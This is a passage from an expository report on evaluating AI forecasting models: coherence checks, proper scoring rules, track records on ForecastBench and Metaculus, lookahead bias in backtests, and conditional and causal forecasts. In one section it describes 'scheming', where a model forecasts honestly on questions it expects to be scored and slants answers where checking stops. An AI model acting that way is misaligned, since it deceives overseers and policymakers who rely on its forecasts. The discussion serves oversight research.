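Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. No one can make a Dutch book against this forecaster, because putting all the probability on one outcome is still a valid probability distribution. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to every question passes their checks on negation and paraphrase. A chess engine that rated every position a draw would also pass all four of Fluri and colleagues' chess checks. De Finetti's theorem guarantees only that *some* distribution fits the answers, and infinitely many distributions are possible.

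Coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, faces the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives two standard objections: a system of beliefs can fit together perfectly without any contact with the world, and any coherent system may have equally coherent rivals that are incompatible with it. Most coherentists respond by granting some initial credibility to beliefs close to experience, which coherence can then strengthen. In physics, limiting cases with known answers play a similar role.

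Yet Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, starts from the fact that in ordinary life people often gather reports from sources they don't much trust, and believe them when the reports agree. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes several witnesses who are as likely to be liars as truth-tellers. Without having colluded, they all name Smith out of ten suspects. Most people would start to suspect Smith.

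Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, worked out when this reasoning is sound. Suppose n sources each report a statement. Each source makes its report with probability p if the statement is true and with a lower probability q if it is false, and x = q/p. Let aᵢ be the probability, before anyone has reported, that exactly i of the n statements are false. Then the probability that all of them are true, given all the reports, is

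a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

If three sources all report that a recession is coming, their identical statements are either all true or all false. With a prior probability of 30%, a₀ = 0.3 and a₃ = 0.7. For x = 0.5, the formula gives a probability of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.125), or 77%, that the reports are true, compared with 46% after a single report. If the sources instead make three different statements that fit together badly, with a 30% chance that all are true and a 70% chance that exactly one is false, the probability that all are true rises only to 46%. Coherence helps in the first case because all three sources would have to be wrong together, which is much less likely than one of them being wrong.

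The formula assumes that the sources are partly reliable and independent. If they answer at random, x = 1 and the probability stays at 30% however well they agree. Bovens and Hartmann illustrate independence with a murder. One witness says the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. These reports fit together, but that means little if the witnesses made up the story together, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them guessed the rest from it.

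Bovens and Hartmann found that no single measure of coherence works in every case, even when the sources are independent and partly reliable, because which of two sets of reports deserves the bigger increase in confidence can depend on how reliable the sources are. Olsson published another impossibility result in 2005. In *Coherence as a heuristic*, Angere (2008) treats coherence more modestly, as a rule of thumb for assigning probabilities when knowledge is incomplete, and asks how useful that rule is.

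Answers from a single language model meet the independence condition poorly. Within one session, later answers depend on the text of earlier ones, as if witnesses had conferred. This may be why the incoherence nearly vanished when Andrews and Sarkar asked for all 14 probabilities together, and the greater coherence is no reason to think the probabilities became more accurate. Answers from separate sessions can't influence one another, but they still come from the same network with the same training. Suppose its training data led a model to treat a planned cut in interest rates as certain. Its forecasts for growth, unemployment and house prices may then fit together well and all be wrong because of that one mistake, like the accounts of the witnesses who guessed the rest of the story from the jacket.

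Potash's models often gave direct and combined answers that disagreed, which suggests the two were at least partly independent. But his results mainly support distrusting answers that disagree. Even where a model's two routes agreed to within 0.1, its direct answers missed the truth by 0.21 to 0.41 in log-odds on average, or up to about ten percentage points for probabilities near 50%. If a developer trains a model to be coherent, its answers will agree whether or not they are true, so their agreement will be even weaker evidence that they are true.

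People who build coherence checks can accept all of this, because they mostly use the checks to find mistakes. Fluri and colleagues say that passing simple checks is no reason to trust a model absolutely. An overseer can show that a contradiction contains an error without independent sources or a theory of how coherence relates to truth. A shift from 48% in one session to 50% in the next is hardly worth worrying about, but a large contradiction is a good reason to hold back an answer or send it to a human expert.

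Coherence checks are also fast and cheap. They don't need the outcome, so they avoid the delay that raises the cost of checking in Catalini and colleagues' formula. In 2024 Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, and anyone can run them on a new model the day it appears. Li and colleagues paid less than eight cents in total for their 3,360 calls to Jev.

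## Track records: scoring forecasts that have come due

Coherence checks can't distinguish a well-informed forecaster from a consistent one who knows nothing. To do that, the overseer needs a track record, which is the scored results of a forecaster or method on questions that have resolved. The analyst can't score the model's 30% recession forecast this winter, but can look up how the same model did on earlier questions.

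### Keeping the record

The first step is to write the question and the rule that will settle it. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* contrasts asking whether 2027 will be "especially hot" with asking whether one named NASA temperature series will rank it the warmest year on record. Economic questions also have to specify which estimate counts, because statistical offices revise their figures. The first official estimate for the last quarter of 2008 showed American output shrinking at an annual rate of 3.8%, but later estimates put the rate above 8%.

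Next, the overseer logs the probability and the date before anyone knows the outcome, and afterwards scores every question. Otherwise, forecasters could improve their scores by skipping the hard ones. To prevent this, ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, fills in missing answers as 50% and lists only models that answered at least 95% of the questions (Dominus [pseudonym], *The Copier Line*, 2026).

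Profits are a poor substitute for such a log. The Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that a developer at Preseen, a forecasting startup, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. People have heard of this run because it paid off, and nobody keeps count of the developers who lost their money.

A score needs a baseline. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a forecaster who gets 85% of questions right may be good or bad, depending on how hard the questions were. Some baselines take almost no effort, such as always answering 50%, repeating last quarter's figure, or using the past frequency of similar events. A market price is usually much harder to beat.

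### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has probability q but reports p. The Brier score that this forecaster expects on the question is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by reporting q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

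Some natural-looking scoring rules lack this property. If the penalty were simply the distance between the probability and the outcome, an economist who believed the chance of a recession was 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for saying 0%. Training a model on this rule would teach it to overstate its certainty.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. It is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gave 1% to an event that then happened gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. The logarithmic score for the same forecast is 4.6, and it would have been infinite for a forecast of 0%.

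Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe, but a contest may reward something else. If only first place wins a prize, a forecaster who is slightly behind has a reason to exaggerate, since a moderate forecast is unlikely to overtake the leader.

### Calibration, discrimination and the uncertainty of the events

The American meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into three parts. Group the forecasts by stated probability. Let nₖ be the number of forecasts at probability pₖ, hₖ the share of those events that happened, and h the share of all N events that happened. Then

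Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − hₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(hₖ − h)² + h(1 − h)

The first term measures miscalibration. The second measures discrimination, which is how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Better discrimination lowers the score. The third is the uncertainty of the events themselves, which is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

In an invented example, a forecaster gives 80% to 40 events, of which 28 happen, and 20% to another 60, of which 12 happen. The 20% forecasts are perfectly calibrated and the 80% forecasts are ten percentage points too high, so miscalibration is 0.004. Discrimination is 0.060, the uncertainty of the events is 0.240, and the Brier score is 0.004 − 0.060 + 0.240 = 0.184. Someone who answered 40% every time would score 0.240, with perfect calibration and no discrimination.

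Miscalibration is the easier fault to repair. If a forecaster's record shows that events it gave an 80% chance happened 70% of the time, the overseer can read its future 80% forecasts as 70%. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that a correction of this kind lowered the Brier scores of AI forecasters by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Such a correction can't help a forecaster who gives every event the same probability to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

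### How many questions does it take?

Two forecasters answer the same questions, and the overseer wants to know which is better. Let d be the true difference between their mean Brier scores and s the standard deviation of the difference on a single question. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the overseer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

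independent questions. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For illustration, let d be 0.01 and s be 0.1. The formula gives about 785 questions. An economic statistic that comes out four times a year would take 196 years to supply them.

Larger differences take fewer questions to detect, but often still too many. In the earlier example, two models put the chance of a recession at 30% and 10%. If 30% were right, as before, and the models repeated these forecasts for one independent year after another, the mean difference in their scores would be 0.04 and the standard deviation about 0.18. The overseer would need roughly 165 years to tell which model was better.

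These numbers hold only if the questions are independent, and economic questions rarely are. Growth, unemployment, car sales and house prices in 2027 all depend on whether there is a recession, and a forecaster who gets that wrong will probably lose on all four. If questions come in groups of m, and the score differences within a group have correlation ρ, the required number of questions is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, again chosen for illustration, it rises from 785 to about 2,900.

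The practical solution is to pool questions from many subjects and countries. The overseer then gets results within months, but they measure skill at forecasting in general and only partly skill at forecasting recessions.

### Parity on ForecastBench

The best-known pooled comparison of AI systems with skilled humans is the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). Superforecasters are people with outstanding results in earlier forecasting tournaments. Each round of ForecastBench has 500 yes-or-no questions whose answers nobody knows yet. A program generates half of them from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often require judgement about one-off events. Good Judgment noted in *What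 ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) that the questions resolved by then mostly had the shortest horizons.

A system from the startup Cassi AI came first. A one-sided test of whether it and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had values between 0.14 and 0.16. Such results would be common if the machines and the humans were equally good, or if one side were slightly better and the sample were too small to show it. The Forecasting Research Institute claims only that parity fits the results better than an AI lead does. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first from a named AI developer to rank above the median superforecast.

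The human data in this comparison are limited. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered once, on 21 July 2024, and by August 2026 only 57 of their market questions had resolved, according to Dominus. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty, and it warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although they do better in teams that discuss and revise. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter. But the institute shares its main complaint, that the human results are two years old, and has announced a new human round for autumn 2026.

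How well the forecasters appear to do depends a good deal on the baseline. On market questions, the human forecasters and many of the AI systems saw the market's price from ten days before the forecasts were due. Dominus calculated that copying that price would earn 70.9 on the benchmark's 100-point scale, where always answering 50% earns 50. The superforecasters score 75.6 and Cassi's system scores 76.6, but about three quarters of the leaderboard entries score no better than copying. In a stricter comparison, using the market price from the day the forecasts were due, 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better once Dominus had allowed for running 527 tests.

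ForecastBench also runs its own simple models on the same questions with and without the market price. Without the price, their median score was 51.5, barely above the score for always answering 50%. With it, the median was 68.1, and the models would still have scored higher by copying the price. An overseer who wants a forecast on something no market covers should therefore look for the score without the price, which outside developers mostly don't publish.

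### Metaculus, season by season

For its FutureEval tournaments, Metaculus recruits a team of ten professional forecasters, the "Pros", to answer some of the same questions as the AI bots, which can't see the Pros' answers. To compare the two groups, Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros didn't answer and combines their forecasts. The questions concern events a few months away, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026, and some require a number or a choice among several options.

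On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability. A score of −20 means the bots gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros.

| Season | Bot team against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
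| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

The latest result is in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The Pros have finished ahead every time, but in the last two seasons the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. The spring interval, from 99 questions, implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. By the formula above, confirming a true gap of 1.25 points would take around 1,650 questions, so a few more seasons of this size won't be enough to show who is ahead.

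Metaculus reported that nine of the ten Pros still outscored every bot individually in spring. By summer, only four did. Adding more bots to the team didn't help. Wilson found that all 274 together scored −12.08.

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, open to anyone. On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours on his bot and a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. The topics included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. While the contest was under way, Astral Codex Ten noted that forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning.

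A Cup has only about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, so the winner was almost certainly lucky as well as skilled. Partway through the summer contest, Astral Codex Ten found that only two of the spring's top-ten humans and two of its top-ten AIs were in the top ten again. The human entrants also aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with Preseen, compares such placings to exhibition results. That seems about right, though luck is a less likely explanation for three AIs in the top five than for one. The Cup's horizon is four months, and the evidence on long-range and conditional forecasts is much weaker.

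### Backtests and lookahead bias

Developers who don't want to wait can test a model on past events. In a backtest, they choose a date, give the model only information from before that date, and score its forecasts against what happened next. They can run thousands of questions in an afternoon, then change the instructions and run the same questions again, which no human forecaster could do without remembering the answers.

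The method misleads if information from after the chosen date gets in, a problem called lookahead bias. The training data may include the outcomes, or a search tool may return a page that has an early date but was updated later. The choice of questions can also leak information. Someone who writes questions in 2026 about banks in early 2023 will probably think of Silicon Valley Bank, because it failed.

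Very little leakage is enough to spoil a comparison. Suppose a forecaster's true Brier score is 0.20, and the answer leaks on one question in twenty. If the forecaster scores perfectly on those questions, the overall score falls to 0.19. That drop of 0.01 is the same size as the difference that took 785 questions without leaks to detect.

*AI forecasting in 2026* reviews several claims, based on backtests, that AI had matched human forecasters. One system scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). The developers had applied a calibration correction to the system's forecasts but not to the crowd's, and without it the system scored 0.0999. An informal attempt to repeat the result on other questions failed. AIA Forecaster, a more careful effort, scored 0.108 against 0.111 for superforecasters, and its developers found leaked information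 in 1.65% of search results. If leaks had fully revealed the answers to just under 3% of the questions, that would be enough to produce its whole lead. The 1.65% is a share of search results, not of questions, so these numbers can't show whether leaks produced the lead.

Telling the model to ignore what it has learned doesn't solve the problem. The same synthesis cites a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend not to know the outcome.

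In economics, the training data contain many of the numbers that a backtest would have a model predict. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that language models could reproduce exact past values of major economic indicators from before the end of their training data. When told to use only what people knew at the time, the models still made "forecasts" as accurate as recall. Hiding company names in a text helped little, because the models could often identify the company from small clues.

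Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found in *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve Board paper, that the models they tested mixed the first published estimate of a statistic with later revisions, and figures for one period with those for the periods around it. A model asked to forecast as if it were late 2008 may therefore start with a better picture of the economy than any economist had then, even if it can't recall the figure it is forecasting.

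The safest backtest uses only events from after the model's training ended, which again leaves few questions to score. Good Judgment describes a test by the *Financial Times* that covered Federal Reserve interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls for what the AI system could have learned in training. The system did about as well as the market, but according to its written explanations, it relied heavily on market prices. The Federal Reserve normally makes eight of these decisions a year, so the test can have included little more than a dozen, far too few to show which of two good forecasters is better.

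### The record of economists

The AI systems' human competitors have a long record, and it is poor on the analyst's question. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared forecasts of economic growth with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Output fell in 153 of the years studied, which the paper counted as recessions. In April of the year before, the average private forecast had pointed to a fall in only five of them. Forecasters lowered their growth forecasts as a recession approached, but too slowly, and they underestimated its size until the recession year was nearly over. Official forecasters did no better than private ones.

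The figure of five out of 153 makes economists look slightly worse than they were. A growth forecast is a single number, and an economist who sees a 30% chance of a slump and a 70% chance of healthy growth may reasonably publish a forecast of 1%. If these economists had published probabilities, a Brier score could have shown whether their warnings were too weak. The slow revisions are harder to excuse, because much of the evidence was already available by the autumn of a recession year.

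A forecaster can have a record like this and still have a good average. Recessions occurred in roughly one country-year in ten, so someone who never predicted one would have been correct about 90% of the time. An overseer who wants warnings of recessions has to score the recession years separately, which leaves far fewer cases to work with.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, regularly publishes evaluations that compare its two-year and five-year forecasts since 1976 with what happened. It also compares them with the forecasts of the White House and of the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about fifty private forecasts. It reports the mean error, which shows whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low, and the root mean square error, which also counts errors that cancel out in the mean. The comparison with the White House isn't perfectly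 fair, because the CBO has to assume that current law will stay in place while the White House assumes that Congress will adopt the president's proposals.

The three sets of forecasts have been about equally accurate, and they have tended to err together. All three missed turning points in the business cycle, and for years they forecast interest rates that were too high. A model that matched the consensus would probably share these errors, and comparing it with the consensus wouldn't reveal them.

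A record of nearly fifty years is unusually long, but it contains only about ten non-overlapping five-year periods. That is too few to rank good forecasters but enough to estimate a rough margin of error, and the CBO has used its past errors to do this. For example, a model's two-year growth forecasts might have had a root mean square error of 1.5 percentage points. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped and centred on zero, and the future resembles the past, then when the model forecasts 2% growth, there is about a two-thirds chance that actual growth will be between 0.5% and 3.5%.

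## From a good record on checkable questions to claims that cannot be checked

A state legislature has access to a model with an excellent record on elections, prices and economic statistics. It wants to know how many jobs a minimum wage of $17 would cost, and nobody will ever be able to score the answer. Legislators who rely on the model anyway are making an inference:

1. The model was accurate on questions that have resolved.
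2. The new question resembles those questions in every respect that affects the model's accuracy.
3. So the model is probably accurate on the new question.

Enough scored forecasts can establish the first premise but not the second, the likeness premise, because it concerns a question outside the record. Most disputes about whether to trust a model on such questions are about the likeness premise.

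### Why more scores don't settle it

Before seeing any record, a legislator might give a 50% chance that the model is accurate on all questions, a 30% chance that it is accurate only where someone can check, and a 20% chance that it is accurate nowhere. A long and excellent record practically rules out the last possibility. But the first two would produce the same record, so the odds between them stay at five to three, and their probabilities become 62.5% and 37.5%. Ten thousand more good scores on the same kinds of question would not change either number.

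The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point in the 1950s with an invented colour, "grue". A stone is grue if someone first examined it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody did and it is blue. Every green emerald examined before that date is also grue, so the examined emeralds can't show whether the rest are green or blue. People ignore the possibility that the rest are blue because they know of no reason why an emerald's colour should depend on when someone looks at it.

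There are reasons to doubt that a forecasting model's good record on checkable questions carries over to claims that cannot be checked. Developers can score a model only on questions with known answers, so they improve it on those. The model may also rely on shortcuts that exist only for those questions, such as the market prices that ForecastBench's simple models used. There are no market prices for counterfactual questions, such as how many jobs a state would have had under a law it didn't pass.

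These gaps in skill would be unintentional, but a model might also behave differently on purpose. Bowkis and colleagues call a model "scheming" if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Such a model could forecast honestly on questions it expects to be scored and slant its answers on the rest. They set scheming aside and argue that undetected errors could mislead people even without it.

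An overseer needs different tests for the two problems. An innocent gap will often widen gradually as questions become less like the familiar ones, so the overseer can measure errors one, two and five years ahead and extrapolate. A scheming model could change its behaviour exactly where the checking stops, and the overseer could not predict that from any trend in the scored answers. The overseer would have to hide which questions will be scored. This is possible for questions about next quarter's inflation, but a model can tell from the wording that a question about the year 2100 won't be scored.

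Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure how well performance carries over to a task that nobody can evaluate. Researchers can instead move away from ordinary forecasts in steps and check how much accuracy remains after each one.

### Distance in time

Forecasting skill carries over well to questions a few months out. According to the Hindustan Times, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. There is little evidence about forecasts beyond ten years. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* examined old forecasting exercises and concluded that it is hard to learn much from them, because many of the forecasts were too vague to score and few included probabilities.

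The Forecasting Research Institute designed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly to find out whether short-run accuracy is a guide to long-run judgement. From June to October 2022, it brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares each person's accuracy on those 38 with the same person's estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

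Part of this may be noise, because thirty-eight questions give only a rough measure of a person's skill, and errors in measuring skill push a correlation towards zero. Many of the questions also concerned unlikely events or slow-moving trends. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. A good score could therefore reflect caution more than insight into how the world works.

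But the tournament also showed more directly that a short-run record can't settle a long-run dispute. The experts and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate on the resolved questions, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic about the more distant future, especially about the threat from AI. Two different probabilities for the same event can't both be right, so at least one group had a respectable record and a mistaken long-range forecast.

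The participants had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to receive an embarrassing score. As support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. However, a careful thinker whose theory predicts slow change at first and rapid change later would make the same pattern of forecasts, so we can't tell from the forecasts alone which explanation is right.

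Some evidence comes from long-range forecasts that have come due. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasters judged which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997, also which would see their borders change or a region secede. The table gives average Brier scores over all three periods.

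| Subject | Specialists | Others | Share of 25-year questions with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 | 12% |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 23% |

Specialists in proliferation beat the other forecasters, and over 10 and 25 years they clearly beat a rule that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. They also raised fewer false alarms. When they put a country's chance of proliferating above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage, and errors about borders grew 2.5 times as fast as errors about proliferation as forecasts looked further ahead.

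This suggests that an overseer should look for a record on the same subject as the long-range question, because a general record may hide differences between subjects. But the comparison covers only two subjects, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the evidence as too weak for sweeping conclusions.

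In 1997, proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while other respondents said 13% and 18%. There was no nuclear attack by 2022, so the specialists scored better. But this is very little evidence that they were more skilled forecasters, because the absence of an attack favours a forecast of 11% over one of 18% by only 0.89 to 0.82, or about 1.09 to 1. An attack would have reversed the ranking.

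For the next 100 years, the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group was more skilled is no help in choosing between them. A coherence check does reveal a difference in how they got there. If the risk f in each period is constant and the periods are independent, the risk over T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A risk of 5% per decade comes to 40% over a century, which is what the specialists said. The others' 13% per decade would come to 75%, so their answers are consistent only if they expected the danger to decline. The comparison is rough because these are group averages, and the specialists' consistency doesn't show that 40% is right.

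### Why AI progress surprised good forecasters

A habit that earns a forecaster good scores on questions about the next few months may lead to worse forecasts about the next ten years. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives the example of expecting things to change more slowly than people think, which is often good advice in the short term.

AI progress seems to be an example of this. The 2022 tournament asked about language models' scores on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). It also asked when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. These are the probabilities that participants had given to the outcomes that occurred, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports them.

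| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters had excellent records on other subjects, but they did worse here than people who knew the field. The mistakes continued after 2022. Astral Codex Ten's list of later failures includes a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics.

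One defence of the superforecasters is that the four outcomes in the table have a common cause. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If the same underlying progress produced all of them, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities. Good forecasters will sometimes see an event happen after giving it a 2.3% chance. On this reading, the record contains one large error, and there is no reason to expect it to recur.

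The other explanation is that superforecasters' usual method works badly for forecasting AI. They typically start from how often something has happened in the past and then adjust a little for present circumstances. People who reasoned from a theory about what larger models could do made more accurate forecasts. The repeated misses after 2022 favour this explanation somewhat, since forecasters had time to notice the first misses and correct for them.

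The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the median domain expert expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million. Forecasters should not expect faster change in every field, because applying the correction learned from AI would have made these forecasts worse.

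AI forecasters now do about as well as superforecasters on ordinary questions, but that doesn't guarantee that they do better on questions about AI progress. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that a model told to assume fast AI progress merely raises all its AI-related estimates, without working out what the assumption implies.

### Conditional questions

A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens, such as the chance that employment will fall if the state raises its minimum wage. This is closer to what a policymaker needs. An overseer can score the forecast if the condition comes true but otherwise has to discard it, just as a prediction market refunds the bets. A record of scored conditional forecasts therefore over-represents conditions that were likely to come true. It is little help in judging forecasts about unusual policies,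 where advice might be most valuable.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand conditional questions. Staff at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought that AI systems still trailed the best superforecasters on these questions, but wouldn't guess whether the systems were better or worse than an average intelligent person. They were preparing a benchmark to find out. This account is second-hand and includes no numbers, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. It shows that success on ordinary questions didn't automatically carry over to conditional ones, but it doesn't show how large the gap is today.

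### If it happens, and if someone makes it happen

Even a perfect conditional forecast can be bad policy advice. Suppose, as an invented example, that the economy is strong half the time, and that a state raises its minimum wage 80% of the time when the economy is strong and 20% of the time when it is weak. The chance that employment grows over the next two years is as follows.

| | Strong economy | Weak economy |
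|---|---|---|
| Wage raised | 70% | 20% |
| Wage not raised | 80% | 30% |

Raising the wage reduces the chance of growth by ten percentage points, whether the economy is strong or weak. But a forecaster who learns only that a state raised its wage should infer that its economy is probably strong. The correct conditional forecast for the chance of growth is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. For a state that left its wage alone, it is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%. Growth is therefore 20 points more likely where the wage went up, even though the increase itself makes growth less likely.

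The causal question is what would happen if someone imposed the increase regardless of the economy. Then the economy would be strong half the time, as usual, and the chance of growth would be 45% with the increase and 55% without it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do(X)" for an action of this kind. With z for the state of the economy, the two quantities are

P(Y | X) = Σ P(z | X) × P(Y | X, z)

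P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(z) × P(Y | X, z)

The conditional and causal forecasts differ only in how they weight the cases. The conditional forecast uses the kinds of economy in which states choose to raise the wage, while the causal forecast uses all economies in their normal proportions. A model that gave 60% and 40% would earn an excellent record on conditional questions, but a legislature that treated the difference as the effect of the law would get even the direction wrong.

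A model could try to construct causal forecasts by answering many conditional questions, one for each combination of background circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human forecaster but manageable for a machine. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company does something similar, though no study has measured how well it works. If the list of circumstances omits something that influences both the law and employment, the bias remains, even though the forecast looks just as precise.

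### Replaying a game

Researchers can use a computer game to observe what would have happened under different conditions, which the historical record cannot show. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization, in which rival civilizations found cities, develop technologies and fight. Forecasters receive a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast its state at intervals from turn 90 to turn 270. To ask a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, and run the altered copy. They can then score forecasts of the change's effects.

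The first questions were ordinary forecasts. Nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an average Brier score of 0.205 on questions 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210. The last two scores are worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. The models answered questions about the contents of the report almost perfectly, so misreading it can't explain much of their poor forecasting. In a companion analysis of how much gold each civilization would hold, about half the results at the longest distances fell below a level that only 10% should have fallen below.

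The game also directly tests whether a record carries over. Among 30 models, rankings on real-world questions from ForecastBench correlated at 0.63 with rankings on game forecasts 30 turns ahead. At 150 turns the correlation was 0.17, too small to distinguish from chance, and at 210 turns it was 0.48. A good record on real events was thus a fair guide to forecasting skill in an unfamiliar world at the shortest range, but a much less dependable one at longer ranges.

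Lee and colleagues have run only two pilots on causal questions. In one they switched a civilization's government to a republic, and in the other they gave it 500 extra gold. All nine models forecast the altered game better when they knew about the change, with average gains between 0.013 and 0.062. In a control run with Claude Opus 4.5, however, an empty condition hardly affected the model's Brier score, while the switch to a republic worsened it from 0.169 to 0.360. Lee and colleagues conclude that the content of the condition matters, not just the word "if". The result also suggests that a model can change its forecasts sharply in response to an intervention and still get the effects badly wrong.

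So far, the benchmark compares each forecast with a single continuation of the game, in which one lucky battle may matter more than the intervention. Lee and colleagues propose replaying each starting position many times with different random numbers, which would show how likely each outcome is. They also plan to collect conditional forecasts from a large set of unaltered games, so that researchers can check whether a model that does well on conditional questions confuses them with causal ones.

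Freeciv has fixed rules, and its simulated rulers follow programmed strategies, while real employers and legislators learn and adapt. A model's error in the game is therefore a poor estimate of its error about a state economy. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the differences in accuracy between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts may be similar in the game and the real economy. This is plausible but untested, and it again assumes that the two are alike.

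### LaLonde's test

Policy analysts can test a method by finding a policy whose effect a randomised experiment has measured, applying the method without using the experiment's control group, and comparing the two answers. The economist Robert LaLonde published the classic test of this kind in 1986.

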